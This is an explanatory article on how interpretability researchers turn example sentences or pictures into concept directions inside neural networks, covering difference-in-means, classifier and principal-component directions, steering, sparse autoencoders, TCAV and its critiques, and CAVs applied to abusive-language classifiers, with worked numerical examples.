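# Defining Concepts by Example Sentences in Language Model Interpretability

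## How example sentences become a direction inside a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers in between correspond to. A researcher may want to know, for example, whether a model internally represents a concept such as honesty, grief or fairness. One common way to find out is to write or generate sentences that express the concept, run them through the model and record the numbers in between. The researcher then does the same with sentences that do not express the concept, and uses the two sets of recordings to compute a single direction in the model's internal space, which then stands for the concept.

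Researchers use example sentences to define concepts because single words often can't. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "The earth is flat" is untrue, although no single word in it is untrue. They add that the pair "king" and "queen" could stand for gender, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards. Sentences narrow down the meaning, and language models can now write them in bulk. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, had GPT-4 write about 30 short texts for each of 40,000 words and computed a direction for each word.

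A set of texts about grief will probably also share hospital vocabulary and the past tense, and anything the texts share that the comparison texts lack can end up in the direction. The working definition of the concept therefore consists of the examples, the comparison texts and the arithmetic used to compute the direction, which is the easiest of the three to specify. In every case, we need to ask whether that definition captures the concept or only something that appeared alongside it in the examples.

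### From a sentence to a point

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "truthfulness" may become "truth", "ful" and "ness". A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. The vector's value at a given token after a given layer is called an activation. It is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

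A twelve-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 384 such points, one for each token at each layer, and researchers usually want only one. Most choose a middle layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across studies of sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer worked best.

Choosing which token to read takes more care. In these models a token's vector draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence, and many researchers use that one. Others average the activations over all tokens, a form of pooling. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple true and false statements and read the activation at the closing full stop. When they read at the last word instead, the largest differences between activations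 sometimes depended on the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, wrapped each text in a template that asks about the concept, such as "Consider the happiness in the following scenario". Accuracy dropped sharply without the template, so the wording of the question became part of the definition too. By default they read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, but they also tried reading them at the word "happiness". When they added a suggested answer to the prompt of a small Llama 2 chat model, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at "happiness". Presumably the activations at the last token reflected the suggested answer as well as the concept.

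### Three ways to compute the direction

Once each text has become one point, the points from texts that express the concept form the positive set. The others form the contrast set, which may come from random text, neutral text, texts about other concepts or texts about a named opposite. The choice of contrast texts has large effects, as the later tests on emotion and pain show.

**Difference in means** is the simplest construction. Average each set and subtract:

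v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive set and μ₋ is that of the contrast set. Computing their difference requires no fitting or tuning. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the subtraction cancels whatever paired texts share, so the method works best with pairs that differ only in the concept. The pairing matters only for writing the texts, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages however the texts are paired.

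**The normal of a linear classifier** comes from a different exercise. One fits a formula that gives each activation h a probability of belonging to the positive set:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression fits w and b so that the resulting probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier's prediction changes where w·h + b = 0. This boundary is flat, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the positive side. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this version for image models in 2018 and called it a concept activation vector.

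A close relative, the linear discriminant, needs no step-by-step fitting:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The matrix Σ records how widely examples of the *same* set scatter in each direction. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of Σ turns it away from directions in which the examples scatter a lot, since a difference there is a poor guide to which set a text came from. If the scatter is equal in every direction, the discriminant points the same way as the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds the discriminant direction, given unlimited data and two classes with the same scatter, but real data sets rarely meet these conditions.

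**The top principal component of paired differences** is the method Zou and colleagues used for what they call representation reading. They form pairs of texts, subtract one activation from the other and scale each difference to length one:

dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

They then take the first principal component of these differences, meaning the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 pairs usually sufficed. The pairs can even be random and unlabelled, on the assumption that the concept is the main thing that varies in the material. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means "more honest". The software framework *EasySteer* (2025) does this by comparing average scores and flipping the direction if the contrast set scores higher.

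### The same eight points, four directions

A small example shows how much the choice of construction can matter. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Four contrast texts have activations at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), and four positive texts have activations at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4). Both sets form the same diamond shape, taller than it is wide, but the positive set is two units further right and two units higher.

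The activations of the contrast texts average (0, 0) and those of the positive texts average (2, 2), so the difference in means points along v = (1, 1). To score a text for the concept, we project its activation h onto this direction by computing v·h, which here is the sum of the two coordinates. This kind of linear readout is called a linear probe. The contrast texts score −1, 1, −2 and 2, and the positive texts score 3, 5, 2 and 6.

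Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen contrast example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, the positive example scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs and ties in the other, where both score 2. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or about 0.97.

Within each set, the horizontal variance is 0.5 and the vertical variance is 2. To find the linear discriminant, we divide each coordinate of the mean difference (2, 2) by its variance. This gives the direction (4, 1), which puts more weight on the horizontal coordinate because it varies less. The contrast texts now score at most 4 and the positive texts at least 6, so the AUROC is 1.

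The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For (1, 1) and (4, 1) it is 5/(√2 × √17), about 0.86, an angle of 31 degrees. Logistic regression without any penalty on large weights gives another direction, (2, 1), because on sets that a line can separate, it tends towards the line with the widest gap on either side.

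The principal component method performs worst. If one pairs the texts in the order listed, the concept shifts every pair by the same amount, (2, 2), so the differences have no direction of greatest variation. Im and Li (2025) describe this failure in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. If one swaps the partners of the last two pairs, the raw differences vary only vertically, and the method gives (0, 1). Flipping the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues do in some of their set-ups, recovers (1, 1) for the original pairing.

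| Construction | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Linear discriminant | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Top component, two partners swapped | (0, 1) | 0.81 | 0.71 |

So the same examples can define four different "concepts", two of which sort the examples perfectly. In real models, the directions can differ far more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three methods of finding a direction that separates cases where a model obeys its developer's standing instructions from cases where it obeys the user instead. All three separated the cases cleanly, but the difference in means was nearly perpendicular to the other two directions. Its average absolute cosine was 0.022 with its covariance-corrected version and 0.069 with logistic regression. Two random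 directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have an absolute cosine about as small as the first figure. A space with that many dimensions has many directions that separate two sets of texts.

Mean-difference directions have an advantage over classifier directions in stability, which is separate from accuracy. Stability matters because a direction that changes with the topics of the example sentences defines the concept poorly. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics into halves and computed a direction from each half. For one model and English text, the two mean-difference directions agreed at 0.724, while the two classifier directions agreed at only 0.182. The comparison slightly favors the mean difference, because the paper used the layers where the mean-difference directions agreed best. For three models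 on Yoruba text, the interval for the gap between the methods included zero.

### Reading a concept and pushing on it

Besides probing, a direction has a second use. One can add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is generating text, and see whether the output changes:

h → h + αv

Researchers call this steering, and α sets its strength. They can also remove a direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it, which gives h − (v·h / ‖v‖²)v. Luo and colleagues warn that this removes too much when concepts overlap. For example, removing "red" from "red apple" also removes some of "apple", unless the two directions are at right angles.

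The eight points suggest that the best direction for reading need not be the best for steering. Adding (2, 2) to any contrast point gives exactly a positive point. Moving the same distance from the centre of the contrast set along the discriminant direction, (4, 1), ends near (2.7, 0.7), about 1.5 units from the centre of the positive set. The discriminant tilts sideways because this helps sort the points, but the tilt does not help move a point from one set to the other.

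Experiments on real models mostly support this. Marks and Tegmark computed truth directions from statements about cities and used them to push models towards labelling false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, even though the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. The gap nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Zou and colleagues saw a similar split with directions for how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression identified pleasantness most accurately but barely altered the model's behaviour.

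Im and Li prove that the mean of the differences is the optimal steering vector, defining "optimal" as giving the smallest average squared distance between the shifted contrast activations and their positive partners. An average always minimises squared distance, so the theorem is weaker support for the method than their experiments. On multiple-choice questions about refusing requests, steering a Llama chat model with the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier direction and 64% for the principal component. The ranking was similar for most of the other behaviours they tried.

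The most careful comparison so far comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, measured by how far each push shifted the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They also tested a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the difference in means:

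w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps the correction for scatter, and a very large λ gives back the difference in means. Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering always worked best with a direction closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered better than either. Much of that gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

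A high AUROC is evidence that a direction sorts texts by the concept, but it is little evidence that the model relies on that direction. Showing that requires a steering test or something similar.

### The assumption of a straight line

All these methods rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and count 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022.

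The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that *every* feature a network uses is a linear direction. This is almost certainly false, since GPT-2 and Mistral models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and other models place numbers along a spiral. The weak form is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that nothing could refute this version, because one can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses.

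Lee and colleagues prefer to test one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and data set. They also separate the claim that a linear probe can recover a feature from the claim that the model uses it. This seems right, and one of their cases shows why the description of the feature matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for black and white discs were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The network contained the information about the board, but "black" and "white" were the wrong labels for recovering it with a linear probe. Similarly, if a set of example sentences fails to produce a good direction for fairness, the model may have no such concept, or it may use different categories from those of the person who wrote the sentences.

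The mathematical support is also weaker than people who cite it suggest. The best-known proofs that concepts form directions apply to a model's final layer, but most people who compute concept directions do so in the middle layers, where the experimental evidence for linearity is strongest. There is no settled explanation for why the proofs and the strongest evidence concern different layers.

Walker (2024) notes in *Concept Boundary Vectors* that the method also assumes, though this gets less attention, that the activations for a concept are similar enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning. This may be true of "written in French", but it is less obvious for grief, since sentences about grief might describe a funeral, a divorce or an old photograph. Subtracting the average activations of almost any two sets of text, however arbitrary, gives a direction, so getting a direction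 does not show that the assumptions hold.

### Specifying a concept and discovering one

The methods described so far all begin with a person who already has a concept in mind. A rival approach finds concepts in the activations first and names them afterwards. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations without labels.

The SAE takes in an activation x, converts it into a list z that may be much longer than x, and then tries to rebuild x from z. The catch is that nearly all entries of z must be zero. One version of the training enforces this with a penalty, by minimising

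‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and the second term grows with the total size of the entries of z. Another version simply keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The hope is that since any one piece of text involves only a few ideas out of the very many a model can handle, a network forced to describe each activation with a few active parts will settle on parts that match ideas. Each entry of z has its own direction, which the SAE adds in when it rebuilds x, and that direction is an SAE feature.

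At this point the feature is only a number in a list. To name it, researchers collect texts on which it is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. They can check the answer by having a language model label new texts for the proposed concept, then comparing those labels with the feature's activity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reproduce examples in *Position*, including a feature for the Byzantine Empire, active on English, French and Spanish text, and one for things that end in "it".

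Peng and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether the concept is an input to the task or an output of it. Someone who wants to detect or steer fairness supplies the concept as an input. With SAE features, that person must search a long list of machine-written labels for a match, and may find several partial ones or none. Example sentences avoid this search by defining the concept directly. But they can find only what somebody thought to write sentences about, so they are a poor tool for learning what else a model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a rhyme.

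The distinction also explains why SAEs, after attracting great enthusiasm, lost to simple baselines on large tests of detection and steering (the later comparison on five hundred described concepts gives the numbers). Both tasks start from a named concept. An SAE's reconstruction also holds no more information than the original activation, so a classifier trained on that activation has an advantage. Peng and colleagues do not consider these results final, and cite newer work in which SAE features do better on named concepts, particularly when cost is also compared.

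## Striped zebras: concept activation vectors as Kim and colleagues defined them

The practice of defining a concept by a set of examples comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017, usually cited by its 2018 conference date) set out to measure how much a concept such as stripes matters when a network labels a photo as a zebra. At the time, researchers commonly explained such labels with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affected the label most. Each map covers one photo, so finding out whether ears matter for cats in general requires looking through many maps and judging by eye. Users also can't choose which concepts a map picks up.

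Kim and colleagues wanted a method that people with little knowledge of machine learning could apply to any concept, that worked on an already trained network, and that gave one number for a whole class of images. They made this possible by having users define a concept with example pictures. To define "curly", a user collects pictures of curly hairstyles and curly textures. The pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and "curly" doesn't have to be one of its labels.

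### From example pictures to a score

The user records the network's activations at one layer for the example pictures and for a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The normal to the classifier's decision boundary, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.

To find out whether this direction matters for the label, take a zebra photo x with activation a, and let h(a) be the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from a. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast that score rises as each number in a increases. Kim and colleagues define the photo's conceptual sensitivity as

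S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

This is a directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation starts to move along v. It amounts to steering with a vanishingly small push. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class for which the push helps:

TCAV = (zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photos)

A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the zebra score, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

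Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the class has five photos, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The last column uses the CAV (0.5, 0.87), about 7 degrees away, which the user might get by retraining the classifier with different random pictures.

| Zebra photo | Gradient | S with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | S with CAV (0.5, 0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 2 | (1, −0.7) | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.24 |
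| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.80 | 1.50 |

With the first CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. With the second, the sensitivity for photo 2 changes sign and the score falls to 0.6, although no sensitivity has moved by more than 0.3. The score counts only signs, so photo 2 counts as much as photo 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead, but they chose the share of positive ones because it is easy to interpret.

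### Random pictures also give a direction

A layer of an image network often produces more numbers for each picture than the user has pictures. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two sets of points, whatever the pictures show. A user who labels 30 random photos "stripes" will therefore still get a CAV and a TCAV score.

Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. A real concept should give similar scores from run to run. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of hypotheses, here two. The test removed some false results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer of an image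 classifier. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

The test has two weaknesses. With 500 runs, even a trivial effect is statistically significant. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily. More importantly, only the random pictures change between runs. If all the pictures of the concept share some other feature, that feature will affect every run, and the scores will be very consistent.

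Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a slightly different baseline. They compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained to separate one random set from another. The average score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, but it doesn't have to be.

Concepts such as brown hair and black hair give overlapping CAVs when the user trains each against random pictures. To tell them apart, the user can train a classifier on brown hair against black hair, which gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. With three textures, the user can train on pictures of stripes against pictures of dots and meshes together. Many of the paper's results rely on relative CAVs, so "striped" in those results means striped as opposed to the other textures in the comparison.

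### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers of the time. As expected, red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results exposed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were linked to a particular race, although the networks had no labels for gender or race. Small example sets were sometimes enough. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, "arms" was more important for dumbbells than the other concepts were, which matched earlier signs that the network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it.

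Kim and colleagues checked what a CAV had captured by sorting new pictures by their cosine similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV made from pictures of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women in neckties. They present this sorting as a way to reveal biases in the example pictures, and it is a good one. But the pinstripe result also means that the direction labelled "CEO" was partly a direction for suit cloth, which a significance test that reuses the same CEO pictures in every run would not detect.

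The strongest evidence for the score comes from an experiment with an approximate ground truth. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on photos without captions, where a network that had relied on captions should do badly. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the networks trained with more wrong captions relied on the picture more. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. The test is fair but small, and pictures and captions are much easier to separate than most pairs of concepts.

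They then showed saliency maps from the same experiment to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Nobody in this test saw TCAV scores, so it is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that people do better with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) later tested explanations built from lists of concepts, though not TCAV scores. People predicted a model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0% of the time with example images, a gap much smaller than the spread between participants.

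In the last experiment, a network used photos of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is a sign of a higher grade, and it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. A TCAV score can thus suggest the cause of an error, but Kim and colleagues didn't change the network to see whether the error went away.

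### The same word, different pictures

Later researchers, some of whom applied TCAV to text, found that the choice of examples can matter as much as the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene-classification network, first with pictures from ADE20k and then with pictures from Pascal, another labelled collection. Both sets of CAVs separated their own pictures well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

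Part of this gap may come from the classifier, since classifier directions can disagree even when they come from two halves of one data set. But the classifier can't account for all of it, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same sensitivity in methods that don't use CAVs. One such method explained the label "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20k, and by playthings and roads when it used Pascal. They suspect that differences between the data sets cause this. For example, 12% of the pictures in Pascal contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. They advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data, which limits the freedom to use any pictures one likes.

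They also raise a less discussed problem, which is that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes the network first recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the bedroom. But when they trained classifiers for the concepts, many of the concepts were harder to learn than the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

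Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. They made a synthetic data set, Elements, of coloured and textured shapes to control which properties occurred together. When colours and shapes were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles", as they should. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" also had a high score. The network found every striped triangle in the test images, whatever its colour, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used redness. This seems plausible but not certain, because red is evidence of a triangle in that data set, and a network could use it without making a mistake. They also found that CAVs for colours pointed partly away from each other, so the direction for "red" included "not blue" and "not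 green".

Their study of skin cancer shows how the contrast set can affect CAVs. Doctors had labelled photos of skin lesions for signs such as regular or irregular blood vessels, or the absence of visible vessels. The classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate when the contrast set was random photos, and 60–75% accurate when it was photos where the sign was absent. But with the second contrast set, CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. This was probably because they shared a contrast set, so both partly represented the presence of vessels. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither type of contrast set gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical signs.

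In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the network from the effect of the examples more cleanly. They trained a skin cancer classifier on photos without a certain microscope artifact, so the network can't have learned to rely on it and the artifact's correct importance was always zero. They then examined the network with photos in which the artifact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. As the correlation grew, a linear probe gave the artifact up to 12% of the total importance. The scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high throughout.

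Their own method, ICON, scores all concepts and the class label together, measuring how much of a layer's variation each explains after accounting for the others. By this measure, the artifact explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. When two concepts are correlated, the data can't show how to divide the variation they both explain, so ICON assigns it to the stronger concept by convention. This suits a search for shortcuts, but it could hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

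In another case, ICON indicated that a network that seemed to detect binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to guessing. ICON still covers only the concepts that someone thought to include, but it reports how much of the variation those concepts leave unexplained.

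### Layers and positions

Users compute a CAV at one layer but usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a push along v₁ at an earlier layer has the same effect as a push along v₂ at a later one. If f is the computation between the layers, this requires

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every activation a. They prove that it holds only if f is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along v₁. Real networks don't look like this, since many of them set negative values to zero between layers.

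A CAV could fail this very strict standard and still be useful. The contradictory TCAV scores are more worrying. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, though the classifiers were over 93% accurate at both. In a network trained on ordinary photos, "striped" mattered for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

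The layers usually agree. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for full agreement, and the averages were 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ordinary photos. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 14% of the combinations of class and concept in ordinary photos and 23% in Elements. A user who looks at only one layer can't tell whether the others disagree with it.

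*GCAV* (2025) addresses the problem by merging the CAVs from several layers into one. But if different layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, the merged vector may hide those differences.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the CAV represented stripes on the left. To make use of this, they trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left had a high score for this class, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than chance. A user can compare the two scores to test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the image.

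They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking whether CAVs for related concepts are similar or opposed as expected, and plotting which parts of the image contribute most to each CAV. The first two checks are easy to apply to sentences. None of the three can prove that a CAV represents the concept it is labelled with, but the second was enough to reveal the problem with the blood vessels.

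### Concepts without a flat boundary

Another objection, which Crabbé and van der Schaar raised in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), is that a network trained to tell animals apart need not put all the striped ones on the same side of a flat boundary, as a linear classifier requires. Suppose its activations for tigers lie around (1, 1), for zebras around (−1, −1), for lions around (1, −1) and for cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows. Both pairs average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero even though the striped animals form two clear clusters.

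Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can have curved boundaries and several separate parts. They find the region with a classifier based on distances to the examples. Their new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. On heartbeat recordings, photos of birds and images of handwritten digits, their classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the last layers.

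They also compared both scores with the share of each class that shows the concept, according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. This comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR and the human labels both measure how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the score for the class. For example, nearly all photos of a bird may show a branch without the network using the branch to identify the bird.

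A region also provides no single direction to add during steering, so a vector is still more convenient for anyone who wants both to detect a concept and to steer with it. But the animal example shows that a network can distinguish a concept even without a good vector for it.

### Votes close to zero

The sign-based score has a further weakness, which photo 2 in the table illustrates. Wenkmann and Garreau showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. This held for images, tabular data, text and models that combine images and text. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell at all. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero, because its sign keeps flipping however precisely one estimates the CAV.

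Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend the difference in means, with as many random examples as is practical, when the goal is a stable direction, as in steering. For a stable score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores, which is close to what Kim and colleagues did.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, and the noise pulls the average score towards 0.5, so a concept with a real effect looks weaker than it is. They use all the examples for one CAV and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

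vote(x) = Φ(κ · S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation that noise in the CAV produces in the photo's sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns large negative values into 0, large positive values into 1 and zero into 0.5. The constant κ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero, and a very large κ gives back the original score.

If τ is 0.2 for all five zebra photos and κ is 1, photo 2's vote changes from 1 to 0.58 with the first CAV and from 0 to 0.29 with the second. The class scores change from 0.8 to 0.72 and from 0.6 to 0.66.

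Schnoor and colleagues highlight two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote estimates the probability that the photo's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior expectation either way. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s batches, and under the same noise model its variance is no higher.

They tested both on photos of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The version designed to match the average over batches matched it closely and varied less, while the original score varied most. But the graded votes hardly changed how concepts ranked, so someone who only wants to know which of several concepts matters most may gain little from them. They help more with a concept whose effect is close to zero, where the original score could change from one run to the next.

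In the bird photos, some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a direction for yellow wings, say, may partly be a direction for the species that have them. No change to the score can fix this. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. For some attributes and species, the two reference directions gave considerably different figures for how often the attribute counted in the species' favour.

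## Edited restaurant reviews: concept directions tested against known effects

A score for how much a concept matters to a network is hard to check, because usually nobody knows the right answer. With text, a fairly direct check is to rewrite a passage to change one thing about it, run both versions through the model and see how much the outputs differ. If a concept direction captures the concept, it should predict that difference.

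### From pictures to tweets

CAVs need few changes to work on text. Sentences replace the example pictures, a text classifier replaces the image network, and one activation represents the whole text. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, applied CAVs to classifiers that flag abusive language. They wanted to know whether classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. Some of this abuse was explicit, with insults and profanity, and some was implicit, such as tweets insisting on the name "wuhanvirus".

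They defined each concept by 100 hand-picked tweets. At first they trained a linear classifier to separate these from random tweets, much as Kim and colleagues had done with pictures, but the results varied too much with the choice of random tweets to be reproducible. So they stopped using random tweets and took the concept activation vector (CAV) to be the average activation of five tweets drawn from the 100, repeating the draw 1,000 times. The scoring is much the same as in the original method.

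Two classifiers trained on older data scored 0.92 and 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse. For implicit abuse they scored 0.00 with examples from one collection, and 0.19 and 0.32 with examples from another. Their performance followed the same pattern. Their F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 and 0.69 on a mostly explicit data set but 0.29 and 0.27 on a mostly implicit one.

Without a contrast set, though, the average of any five tweets includes whatever all tweets have in common. Random sets of tweets scored 0.00 here instead of about 0.5, presumably because the common part points away from abuse. A score of 0.00 for implicit abuse could therefore mean that the classifier ignores implicit abuse, or that its effect is too weak to outweigh the common part.

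The retraining experiment is better evidence. Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged each new tweet with two explicit examples and measured how far this lowered the score, expecting implicit tweets to lower it most. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets to one classifier's training data raised its F1 on the mostly implicit set from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding the 4,000 tweets the classifier was least confident about gave 0.54, and adding all 16,000 gave 0.58. The researchers used the test data to choose the best number of tweets for each method, so the gaps may be overstated.

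In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) added a second score that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. They were looking for classifiers that treat any harsh description of a group as abuse, even in a sentence that objects to it. To check the scores, they used 140 sentences calling a group something like "disgusting" and 140 telling people to stop saying so. One of three classifiers was clearly worst at telling the two sets apart, and they report that the concept scores lead to similar conclusions without such a test set.

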